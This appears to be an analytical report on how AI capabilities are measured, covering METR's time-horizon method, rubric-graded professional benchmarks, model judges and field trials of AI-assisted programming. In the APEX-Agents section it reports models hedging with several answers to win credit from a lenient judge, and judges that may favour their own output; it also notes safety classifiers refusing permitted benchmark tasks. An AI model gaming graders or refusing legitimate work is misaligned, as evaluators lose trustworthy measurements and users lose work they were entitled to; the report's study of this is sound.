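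METR has changed the tasks twice. In January 2026, it went from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026). The new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals, but those for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, to about three and a half hours. This widened the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 by 1.3 to 1.9 doublings, depending on the version of GPT-4. The choice of tasks can therefore change the trend as well as the individual horizons.

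*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, as well as open-ended tasks that require judgment, on which models were weaker.

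Faisal, relaying a report by The Information, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and says recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal gives no interval for the one-week figure. To get a narrow interval, METR would need many tasks that take a person well over a week.

A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, means roughly tenfold growth in a year. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The historical rate means only about 3.3-fold growth in a year. Progress has probably accelerated, although some of the difference could come from the new tasks.

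In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra expected more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. GPT-6 Astra's estimated time horizon, about 40 working hours, is between the two forecasts.

### Timing tasks that few people finish

METR's measure requires knowing how long tasks take people, but long tasks are expensive to time. At the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn paid their researchers, four attempts at a 40-hour task would cost about $19,000, and some of the attempts might fail. METR had no usable measurement for 29% of tasks in the January set, often because too few people succeeded. For those tasks, it used a value supplied by an expert. According to Faisal, most human times in the November set are estimates.

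Even measured times can understate how long a task takes a typical person who attempts it, because METR averages only the successful attempts. Suppose two people finish a task in three and five hours, and two others give up after 10 and 12 hours. The geometric mean of the two successful times is 3.9 hours. If the other two would have needed at least as long as they had already spent, the geometric mean for all four is at least 6.5 hours.

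ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data with failed human attempts included. This raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because it increased the estimates of how long the tasks they could do take people. A 12-hour horizon would become 15 to 18 hours. Whether that is a better estimate depends on why people failed, since someone who gives up out of boredom hasn't shown that the task is long.

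People also differ a lot in speed. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. This estimates the effect of hiring consistently fast or slow people, and isn't evidence that METR did so. Including the ordinary uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%.

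The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because, under the formula, if every task really takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon also doubles, which raises the whole trend without changing its slope. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 in the task times changes the date at which models reach a given horizon by about four months, and a tenfold error changes it by only a year.

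An error that grows with the length of the task is more serious. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which would cause such an error, and METR's public data can't rule this out. Suppose the times for one-hour tasks are correct, but the people who did them would need 16 hours for an "eight-hour" task. A model series that appears to go from one hour to eight in a year has really gone from one to 16. That is four doublings instead of three, so the doubling time is three months instead of four. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

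The expert estimates could cause the same problem in either direction, since they are concentrated among the long tasks. If METR times the short tasks correctly but experts underestimate week-long projects, progress looks slower than it is, and if they overestimate them, it looks faster. METR could test this by asking experts to estimate how long tasks take that people have already completed, and checking whether their errors grow with task length.

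Random errors instead weaken the relation between measured human time and success, which makes the fitted curve too flat. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's public data, includes examples in which errors in measured times inflate the inverse of the curve's slope by 5.8% and 10.9%. This makes the estimated 80% horizon too low. In the illustrative case with an eight-hour horizon, the larger inflation would lower the 80% horizon from 1.6 hours to about 1.4, a small change compared with the other uncertainties.

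Another objection is that METR expects the same reliability from models at every task length, although people fail more often on long tasks. If skilled people finish only half of the 20-hour tasks they try, a model that finishes half has already matched them. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that METR's fixed standards therefore probably understate the rate of progress towards human level. The same participant accepts that horizons measured relative to human reliability are quite sensitive to the human baseline. A stronger baseline moved the estimated date of human-level performance from early to late 2026.

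### People who don't know the codebase

Like Mercor's accountants, METR's contractors lack an employee's knowledge of the project, so they have to learn unfamiliar code and work out how to test their changes. METR says its human times therefore probably overestimate how long an expert would take, but it gives no figure for the difference.

If an experienced maintainer were three times as fast as the contractors, an eight-hour horizon would correspond to about two hours and 40 minutes of the maintainer's work. Adjusting for familiarity lowers horizons by converting contractors' hours into employees' hours, whereas counting failed attempts raises them by increasing the estimate of how long tasks take contractors.

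METR defines a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer with little background could do in two hours. This is fair to the models, which start with no background either. It makes the horizon a reasonable guide for a company deciding whether to send a self-contained job to a freelancer or a model, but a poor guide to how many of its own programmers' hours a model can replace.

A model could also benefit from notes, past discussions and other information about the project. The gap between a model and an experienced employee would then depend partly on how well the company has written down what its employees know. METR's tasks largely avoid this dependence because their instructions include everything necessary.

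### Does the curve have the right shape?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by using the models' results to estimate how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for AI, then comparing these estimates with human times.

Difficulty for models rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

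Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation with a flexible curve that all models share. To check that the curve wasn't just following noise, they fitted it on some families of tasks and tested its predictions on others. Their estimates were more accurate than METR's on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the time of GPT-4. For the strongest models, the old and new curves were nearly the same.

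So this criticism has little effect on current estimates. It casts more doubt on the chart's description of progress in 2023 and 2024, when models were crossing the flat region. Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth. They also calculated an ability score for each model without converting difficulty back into human time, and after rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of general programming ability even where the hours on its axis are inaccurate.

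Individual estimates can still look strange. shash42 points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours, yet METR estimated its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model had failed every task that takes people two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve. shash42 also objects to drawing large conclusions about AI progress from only 14 tasks.

METR (2026) examined the same weaknesses and reported in March 2026 that it had fixed a mistake in regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered them by up to 35%. The mix of tasks mattered more, often making the estimate uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction. METR also found that, as its tasks approached saturation, the results were becoming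 more sensitive to such choices.

The 80% horizons are weaker evidence than the 50% ones. METR acknowledges that its formula has too few parameters to fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. If a model improves on very long tasks that it usually fails, the curve becomes flatter, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even though it got no worse at any task. METR says a more flexible curve would be better, but that it started reporting the 80% horizon as an afterthought and wanted a method that was easy to understand. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) argues that the published 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

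*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. METR's curve and a differently shaped one ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of similar size, which gives some reassurance about the ranking. However, the horizons depended on the human baseline and the type of task, so horizons in hours from different collections aren't directly comparable.

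### Extending the trend

METR says that an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. It has also seen no sign of growth slowing. Moss fitted four curves to the larger January 2026 data set and found that all four matched it about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The evidence that horizons have grown quickly is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular forecast of next year's horizon.

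In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares such extrapolations with OpenAI's and Google's data on how employees use their models. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, which implies extrapolated horizons of about nine hours and six hours.

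These extrapolations agree quite well with METR's November estimate. With b = 0.6, an 80% horizon of six to nine hours means a 50% horizon of about 30 to 44 hours, or roughly a working week. Naam's gap therefore probably comes more from the difference between METR's tasks and what employees ask for than from a faulty extrapolation.

Some requests may be impossible, an objection that Naam discusses, and this could also explain much of the difference between the METR and company figures. If 15% of employees' requests were impossible, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. With an eight-hour horizon and b = 0.6, that lowers the 80% horizon from 1.6 hours to about 20 minutes. If more than 20% of requests are impossible, no model can have an 80% horizon. METR largely avoids this problem by checking its tasks, so a fair comparison would require removing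 the impossible requests from the company data.

### Tasks that take weeks

Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks may not follow the pattern found so far. Difficulty for AI could level off again beyond 30 hours, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or rise more steeply. If it levels off, a slightly better model could jump from a one-week horizon to a one-month horizon, which the chart would show as two doublings.

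Cotra gives a reason to expect difficulty to level off somewhat as tasks get longer. It's almost impossible to divide an hour of debugging between several people, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A month-long software project is easier to divide, and one that takes years nearly always consists of smaller pieces. If a model can reliably do each piece and keep good records, it may be able to finish the project even though nobody has tested it on anything that long.

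METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people could work on them at once. Real projects are harder to classify because dividing them up also takes work. Cotra suggests that it might take two months to split a six-month project into pieces clear enough for people who don't know the whole plan to work on.

One of Cotra's colleagues has instead proposed measuring the calendar time a large team would need. If one person would need 400 hours for a project but a team could finish it in 100, the project would count as 100 hours. This would stop long but easily divided projects from inflating the horizon, but it would require METR to time whole teams or ask experts for another estimate.

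## Rubric scores without a professional taking the test

Getting professionals to attempt long tasks is expensive, and many tests of professional work don't include their attempts. Experts write the tasks and a rubric for each one, models do the work, and usually a model judge marks it. A score of 100% means only that the work contains everything the rubric's author asked for. A competent professional who had never seen the rubric might score 95% or 40%, so a model that scores 70% isn't necessarily 30 points below a professional.

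### The same model at 84% and 11%

Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 84.2% on the APEX-Agents test, and SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* reports that it scores 10.9% on another test. Specialists wrote the tasks for both tests, which include finance and law.

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mercor built its test. Teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers spent 5 to 10 days acting out a project, with one member playing the client. They sent emails, did research and made spreadsheets and slides, producing an average of 166 files per project. Professionals then wrote 480 tasks that require those files. One task is to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio from the share price in a valuation model and the earnings in the annual accounts. The rubrics have about four yes-or-no criteria per task, and a model passes a task only if it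 meets all of them.

*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), which the research company SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading. Kan, Megalaa and Patel chose fields where they expect the strongest models to be worth the most money, and left out others such as real estate and insurance. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 12.0%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 November GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%. Claude Fable 5.2 had 16.4%, well ahead of Carbon, although Carbon beats it on APEX-Agents.

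The GDPx leaderboard lists only models. APEX-Agents nearly had a human baseline, because professionals who hadn't worked on the tasks tried 96 of them. They took 1.37 hours on average, compared with the task writers' estimate of 1.70 hours, and the exercise revealed minor problems in 10% of the tasks. Vidgen and colleagues report these times and corrections but not how many of the professionals' answers would have passed. Scoring those answers with the same judge would have cost very little. In a similar check of Mercor's accounting tasks, experts met 99% of the criteria.

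### All or nothing

Scores differ between tests partly because the tests define a pass differently. The data company Surge AI tested models on 100 professional questions about complicated PDF files. GPT-5.5 met about 77% of the criteria on average but met every criterion on only 25% of the questions, so either figure could be reported as the score for the same answers.

The pattern also appears in BusinessCaseBench, a set of business school questions from Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*:

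| Test | Model | Average share of criteria met | Tasks with every criterion met |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents, original version | Gemini 3 Flash | 39.5% | 24.0% |
| Surge AI's PDF test | GPT-5.5 | 76.8% | 25% |
| BusinessCaseBench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4% | 49.6% |

The two columns would be much further apart if mistakes were independent. A model that met each of four criteria 39.5% of the time would then meet all four on only 2.4% of tasks, but Gemini 3 Flash passed 24.0%. Its mistakes must therefore cluster, so that it gets some tasks entirely right and misses most of the criteria on others.

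The difference can be even larger on longer projects. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a benchmark in which models work through projects that would take several weeks, using thousands of emails, transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model but fully solved only 3% of the tasks.

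The strict rule is fairer for some tasks than for others. A valuation with one wrong input is wrong, but a strategy memo that leaves out one of 14 points may still meet the client's needs. Patel and colleagues accept that requiring full marks can be unreasonable on open questions, where even an expert might achieve only a strong partial score.

GDPx uses the strict rule in finance and law by default, and nearly every model scored exactly zero in both at launch. If the 11 fields count equally, a model with a 12.0% average and two zeros averaged 14.7% in the other nine, so the zeros lowered its average by only 2.7 points.

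Refusals lower it further. Some companies run safety classifiers, programs that block requests flagged as dangerous, and these sometimes stop a model from attempting the GDPx tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment. But even if a model scored zero in those three fields, its average in the remaining six would still be only 22%. The pass rule and refusals therefore can't explain most of the difference between GDPx and APEX-Agents.

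Kan and colleagues publish a second leaderboard that leaves out the three fields with refusals and gives partial credit in finance and law. They think either version could be considered correct. Refusals should count when a company is choosing a model to buy, because a refused task doesn't get done. A comparison with professionals' ability should leave refusals out, because a biologist who won't answer a question may still know the answer.

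### Tasks chosen because models fail them

Kan and colleagues wanted tasks that the best models solve less than 20% of the time, so a top score of 12% at launch mainly shows that they succeeded in writing such tasks. The rise to 19.3% within a month is more informative, because the tasks did not change during that time.

Benchmark developers often choose tasks that current models do poorly on, because models would soon score near the maximum on an easy test. APEX-Agents let its task writers try their drafts on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and revise them in response.

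Keeping only the tasks that a model fails can greatly lower its score. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model always solves 40 of 100 draft tasks, always fails 30, and solves each of the other 30 half the time. It would score 55% on the full set. The writers run it once on each draft and keep the tasks it fails, which are the 30 it always fails and about 15 of the mixed ones. If they test the same model again on these 45 tasks, it solves about 7.5 on average, or 17%.

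If people can do 80% of the draft tasks and their weaknesses are unrelated to the model's, they still score 80% after the selection, so their lead grows from 25 points to 63. Another model that is just as good as the first but fails different tasks would score about 55% and appear to be a large improvement.

There is a hint of this in the original APEX-Agents results. The three models that the writers used all scored between 18.3% and 18.4%. Only Gemini 3 Flash (24.0%) and GPT-5.2 (23.0%), which the writers had not used, scored higher. But there are other possible explanations, since GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Flash used about eight times as many tokens as Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4, which the writers also had not used, scored only 15.2%.

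People and models have some of the same weaknesses, which is probably one reason Mercor's accountants did so badly on tasks selected this way.

A human comparison added later can therefore be unfair in either direction. The models used to select the tasks will look too weak, because the test concentrates on their mistakes. A newer model may no longer make those mistakes, and people may then look weak because the tasks are unusually difficult and they haven't improved in the same way. Brand and Burnham say it's unclear how far the selection made APEX-Agents unrepresentative of real work. Giving both people and models a random sample of draft tasks, set aside before any model attempts them, would answer that question.

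Both format and selection affect scores. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier Mercor test that covers similar jobs, as well as primary care physicians, but uses single requests without a project to search through. GPT-5 scored 67.0% on that test and 18.3% on APEX-Agents, or 32.9% with partial credit.

### From 30% to 84% on APEX-Agents

In February 2026, the best score on APEX-Agents was 30%, for Claude Opus 4.6. In September it was 68.6%, for Claude Fable 5.1, and it has since risen to 84.2%, for Carbon. But Mercor changed the test in between, as *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) explains.

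In July, Mercor noticed that some models were giving several answers to questions with only one correct answer. The judge checked only whether the correct answer was present, so these responses received credit. It would be unacceptable for a banker to give a client one valuation based on the mean and another based on the median and leave the client to choose.

Mercor cut the test to 240 tasks and added missing information to the project files. It also told models not to hedge and introduced a judge that gives hedged answers no credit. The penalty lowered some older models' scores by more than 20 points, but the clearer tasks made it easier to find the right answer, and scores rose overall.

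The increase from 30% to 68.6% therefore reflects both better models and a different test. Running Opus 4.6 on the new version would separate the two effects. The later increase to 84.2% is easier to interpret, because the current leaderboard almost certainly uses the new version. The leaderboard's margin of error for Carbon is 4.3 points either way, which is consistent with 240 tasks. If this is a 95% interval, 480 tasks would have given a margin of at most 3.3 points.

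However, Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1* publishes the tasks with reference answers, so developers could train on them. Mercor has also added its own tasks to GDPval. Opus 5.5 scores 88.3% on the public GDPval tasks and 75.8% on the new ones. The new tasks may be harder, but training on the public ones could also explain the gap.

The new version also shows how models handle an underspecified task. Some instructions are only in the project's emails and other documents, and the system prompt tells models that they may need to look there. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the project's messages in 93.1% of its attempts. Kimi K3 searched them in only about 15%, although its success rate was 29.7 points higher when it did. A new employee might also forget to look, or might ask a colleague, which the models can't do in this test.

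### What an expert's answer key shows

The questions in BusinessCaseBench come from teaching cases, in which business school students analyse a company's problem and defend a decision. In one, students advise a hospital on whether to promote an excellent doctor who doesn't fit its collaborative culture. Patel and colleagues collected 615 questions from 238 cases and used software to turn the instructors' solutions into checklists.

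Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 88.4% of the criteria and GPT-5.4 met 87.2%. GPT-4 Turbo, from about two years earlier, met 63.9%. These scores are much higher than those on GDPx, probably partly because the questions were written for students rather than to defeat models.

An instructor's solution is a poor guide to how well an instructor would do on the test, because its author, like the specialists in EuroExec, decided what a good answer should contain. The models would be ahead of another professor who met 75% of the criteria in one afternoon, but behind one who met 95%. Researchers could find out fairly cheaply how instructors would score by asking them to answer questions from cases they have never taught.

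Claude Fable 5, a much larger model, scored 88.0%, slightly below Sonnet 4.6. Patel and colleagues suggest this is because its developers concentrated on software engineering. Scores may also be near the practical maximum. The three models in the main comparison all missed the same 6.2% of the criteria, and some of these may be points that only one instructor would think of.

The checklists are also too generous in one respect, because they don't deduct marks for false statements about things they don't cover. A memo could include every expected point along with an invented sales figure and still get full marks.

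*Xpertbench* (2026), from ByteDance's research group Seed, has 1,346 tasks in fields such as law, medicine, finance and education. The specialists who wrote the tasks also supplied reference answers, and most of the rubrics have 15 to 40 weighted criteria. The best model scored 66%. *Xpertbench* describes the results as a significant "expert-gap", but the missing 34 points are the gap between the best model and a perfect score, which a specialist might not get either.

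The choice of tasks makes the gap even harder to interpret. The writers were told to aim for tasks that models would usually fail, and reviewers then removed those that were too easy for current models. A model that scores 66% on such tasks could score much higher on the same specialists' ordinary work. The 66% also hides large differences between fields, since GPT-5.4 scored 84.65% in finance and 42.84% in science and engineering.

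### An upper limit is not a baseline

One study, *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026), did put expert-written answers through its own scoring system. It used Cochrane reviews, which gather the studies on a medical question and summarise what they show. An AI agent gets the question, searches the web and writes its own conclusion. Filters block the review and anything published after it, so the agent can't simply copy the answer.

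Software splits the agent's conclusion and the original one into single facts, and a model judge compares them:

precision = share of the agent's facts that the review supports × (1 − share that it contradicts)

recall = share of the facts in the original conclusion that the agent's conclusion covers

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an agent states ten facts, of which the review supports five and contradicts one. Precision is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If the agent covers three of the eight facts in the original conclusion, recall is 0.375 and F1 is 0.41, about the same as GPT-6.1 Sol's score of 0.411. The best agent in the main experiment scored 0.337.

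Jung and colleagues then submitted the original authors' conclusions as if an agent had written them, and these scored 0.95. This is an upper limit, because it compares the answer key with itself. The score is close to the 1 that a perfect scoring system would have given, so the scoring works fairly well. The test doesn't measure how other experts would score if they read the same studies and wrote their own conclusions. They might emphasise different outcomes or be more cautious about weak evidence, and lose points for either.

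Jung and colleagues say clearly that 0.95 is not an independent human baseline. A reader who sees it next to 0.411 could easily miss this and conclude that agents are less than half as good as experts. The true human score could be 0.9 or 0.5. Cochrane updates its reviews, so scoring an old conclusion against its replacement would give a rough idea of how much expert conclusions differ. This comparison would probably overstate agreement, because the people who write the update have usually read the old version.

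Some of the results matter even without a human baseline. Depending on the system, between 44.8% and 84.0% of the conclusions contained at least one claim that contradicted the review, which is a problem for a patient who relies on them whether or not doctors would have done better.

### Letting models do the marking

Most of these tests depend on model judges, which can be very accurate when the criteria are narrow. The original APEX-Agents judge agreed with human labels on 98.5% of 747 criteria. On broader questions, people agree with each other less, which limits how closely a judge can match them. In Jung and colleagues' study, two doctors agreed 69% of the time on whether the review supported or contradicted a fact, and the judge agreed with the doctors about as often.

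When an answer must meet every criterion to pass, small grading errors add up. In a test, the new APEX-Agents judge wrongly rejected 8.0% of correct items. If it did so independently on each of four criteria, it would fail 28% of perfect answers, and nobody could score much above 72%. Carbon scored 84.2%, so in normal use the errors must be rarer or concentrated in fewer answers. The highest achievable score is still probably below 100%, for professionals as well as models.

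Bennett and colleagues report that this judge was more accurate than the average of three human graders. But Mercor's research team supplied the correct labels and had also used its labels to tune the judge's instructions. The instructions therefore reflected that team's idea of a hedged answer, which gave the judge an advantage over independent graders.

Models may also favour their own output when grading, as OpenAI found with its GDPval grader. In the original APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash was both the judge and the top scorer. Vidgen and colleagues checked how it had graded its own work on 84 criteria and found one that it had wrongly passed. That's reassuring, but with so few criteria the true rate of wrong passes could be as high as about 6%, and Gemini 3 Flash led GPT-5.2 by only one point.

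*Xpertbench* tries to reduce this bias by showing the judge examples that human experts have marked. However, Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted each rubric before experts revised it, and the draft may have steered the experts towards points that a model would make.

A model judge that prefers its own work can change how the models rank. A preference for model writing in general would matter more in a comparison with professionals, because it would lower every human score. A test that grades only models can't detect this preference.

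### Ranking models against each other

GDPval-AA, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, uses GDPval's 220 public tasks but leaves out the professionals' deliverables. A model judge compares one model's work with another's, and the results become Elo ratings, a system from chess. If two models have ratings A and B, the expected share of comparisons that A's model wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

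A model rated 100 points above another on GDPval-AA wins about 64% of the time. Only the difference between ratings matters, so adding 500 points to every model would leave those win rates the same. As Brand and Burnham point out, GDPval-AA therefore can't give a win-or-tie rate against people. The top model could have the same rating whether it was far better or far worse than a professional.

GDPval and GDPval-AA have similar names, which makes the difference between them easy to overlook. Kan and colleagues note that GDPval and its derivatives remain the most popular general test in announcements of new models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists GDPval-AA among its additional tests and gives more prominence to AA-Briefcase, which also produces Elo ratings from comparisons between models.

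Entering the professionals' deliverables in GDPval-AA as another competitor would give the professionals a rating. If a tie counts as half a win, GPT-5.2 Pro's results on OpenAI's version would put it about 120 points above them. But those comparisons were made by human graders, and GDPval-AA uses models as judges, so the figure can't be carried over directly. The model judges would have to compare the professionals' work with the models' work, and someone would have to check that the judges don't give higher scores to writing that resembles their own.

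## Field trials and workplace data

A model's high test score is useful to an employer only if the model also does well at ordinary work. Researchers can test this with a field trial, which randomizes when people may use AI while doing their real jobs. The best-known field trial, from early 2025, found that AI made experienced programmers slower, but the AI tools it tested are now long out of date.

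### METR's first trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with 16 programmers. All regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

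Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Together they completed 246 tasks, which took two hours each on average. When they could use AI, most worked in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Listing the tasks before random assignment avoids a problem in some earlier field studies, which counted lines of code or the number of changes. AI can raise both without anyone getting more done, for example by writing longer code that does the same thing.

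The trial measured the change in working time:

change = average time with AI allowed / average time without AI − 1

| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast beforehand | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The measured slowdown was 19%, but its size is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. At 19%, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, although the programmers expected it to take 76. Afterwards, they thought AI had reduced their time by 20%, so they would have guessed that the same task takes about 149 minutes without AI (119 / 0.8).

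Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they knew fairly well which tasks were long, but they misjudged how AI would affect those times.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. The programmers expected too much of AI, and they already knew their code very well. The projects were large and complicated, and the models lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. The models were also unreliable. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI output.

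Lack of practice is a less convincing explanation. Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before, but they were slowed down by a similar amount as the others. With 16 people, though, comparisons between subgroups are weak evidence.

Other experiments had found that AI sped programmers up by 21% and 56%, but on artificial tasks. In one, programmers built a very basic web server, which is much easier for a model than changing unfamiliar code in a million-line project. Becker and colleagues accept that AI might have helped a lot on small new projects even in early 2025.

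### When programmers won't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, 10 of whom had also been in the first, and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced working time by 18% for the returning programmers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

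METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. Over all ten tasks it saves 20 hours out of 100, or 20%. If the programmer keeps those two tasks out of a trial, the trial will find a saving of only 5%.

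The trial had other problems. Some programmers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest ones, working without AI would look faster than it was. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work without AI. Some programmers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they had trouble saying how long the task had taken.

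The size of the error in the result depends partly on whether programmers can tell which tasks AI helps with. The first trial gives some reason to doubt that they can, so AI may have saved less time on the missing tasks than they believed. But the tools had improved a lot by late 2025, and METR thinks AI was probably speeding these programmers up by early 2026.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants used AI and were randomly assigned a model. They had eight hours of working time to speed up a program that trains a model. Participants with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

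This removes the main reason for refusing to take part, and nobody can hold back tasks because METR sets the task. However, the pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. It also covers only one task, which a program can score, so it is less like ordinary work than the first two trials.

### Code that passes its tests

Many coding benchmarks rely on automatic checks. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source projects. A model writes a change to the code, and a program runs tests to see whether the change works. In a real project, a maintainer (someone responsible for the code) also reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the project.

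In a study METR (2026) reported in March, four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 changes that AI models had written in response to 95 problem reports. Of these changes, 265 had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell the maintainers which changes AI models had written.

The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human changes, even though the projects had already accepted all of them, so merge decisions depend heavily on the reviewer. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% merge rate would get 50%. The adjusted merge rates were still about 24 percentage points lower than scores on the automatic tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' changes that passed the tests.

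Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke another part of the program or didn't fix the reported problem, errors that the tests had missed.

A test checks how code behaves in situations the test's author thought of. A maintainer also has to consider whether other people can understand and change the code later. A solution can pass every test but duplicate code from elsewhere in the project, or fix only the example in the bug report. Similarly, a spreadsheet total typed in by hand may be correct at first, but it will be wrong once an input changes.

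Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that tests in open-source projects often check for one specific change, so they may reject other solutions that work just as well. METR's maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 problem reports and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one. With so few reports, the true rate could be as high as about 19%, but even that wouldn't close the gap.

The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it. METR thinks better prompts and feedback could fix many of the problems. On the other hand, the maintainers made the models' job easier by ignoring the usual requirement to include new tests.

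The changes were also small, averaging about 17 lines in the human solutions. METR's own staff had earlier reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks that needed much larger changes, averaging over 500 lines. Becker and colleagues had seen agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet get the main functionality right on some of the projects in their trial but leave out documentation and tests.

This makes the slowdown in the first trial less surprising. The best models of that time solved 40–52% of the problems in SWE-benchVerified. If maintainers would have rejected half of those solutions, only about 20–26% of the models' attempts were usable without changes. For comparison, GPT-5 had to succeed on 28% of GDPval's tasks for people to save any time by trying it first.

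The newest model in the maintainers' review was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the 24-point gap may be very different today. METR found weak evidence that test scores were rising faster than merge rates, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when it looked only at models that were the best available at their release. Repeating the review with current models, and letting them respond to comments, would be much more informative than extending the old trend.

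### Time saved in business work

Some evidence from business doesn't compare working with AI to working without it. The KPMG study, for example, compared people using an agent to the agent working alone, so it can't show how much time the agent saved them or how much it improved their work.

It is also unclear who gains most. Becker and colleagues note that earlier studies, in programming and other work, tended to find the largest gains among less experienced workers. Among the accountants in the Stanford study, however, senior staff gained more. Both findings could be true, because a tool that supplies missing knowledge helps beginners most, while a tool that does the work but sometimes makes mistakes is more useful to someone who can spot them.

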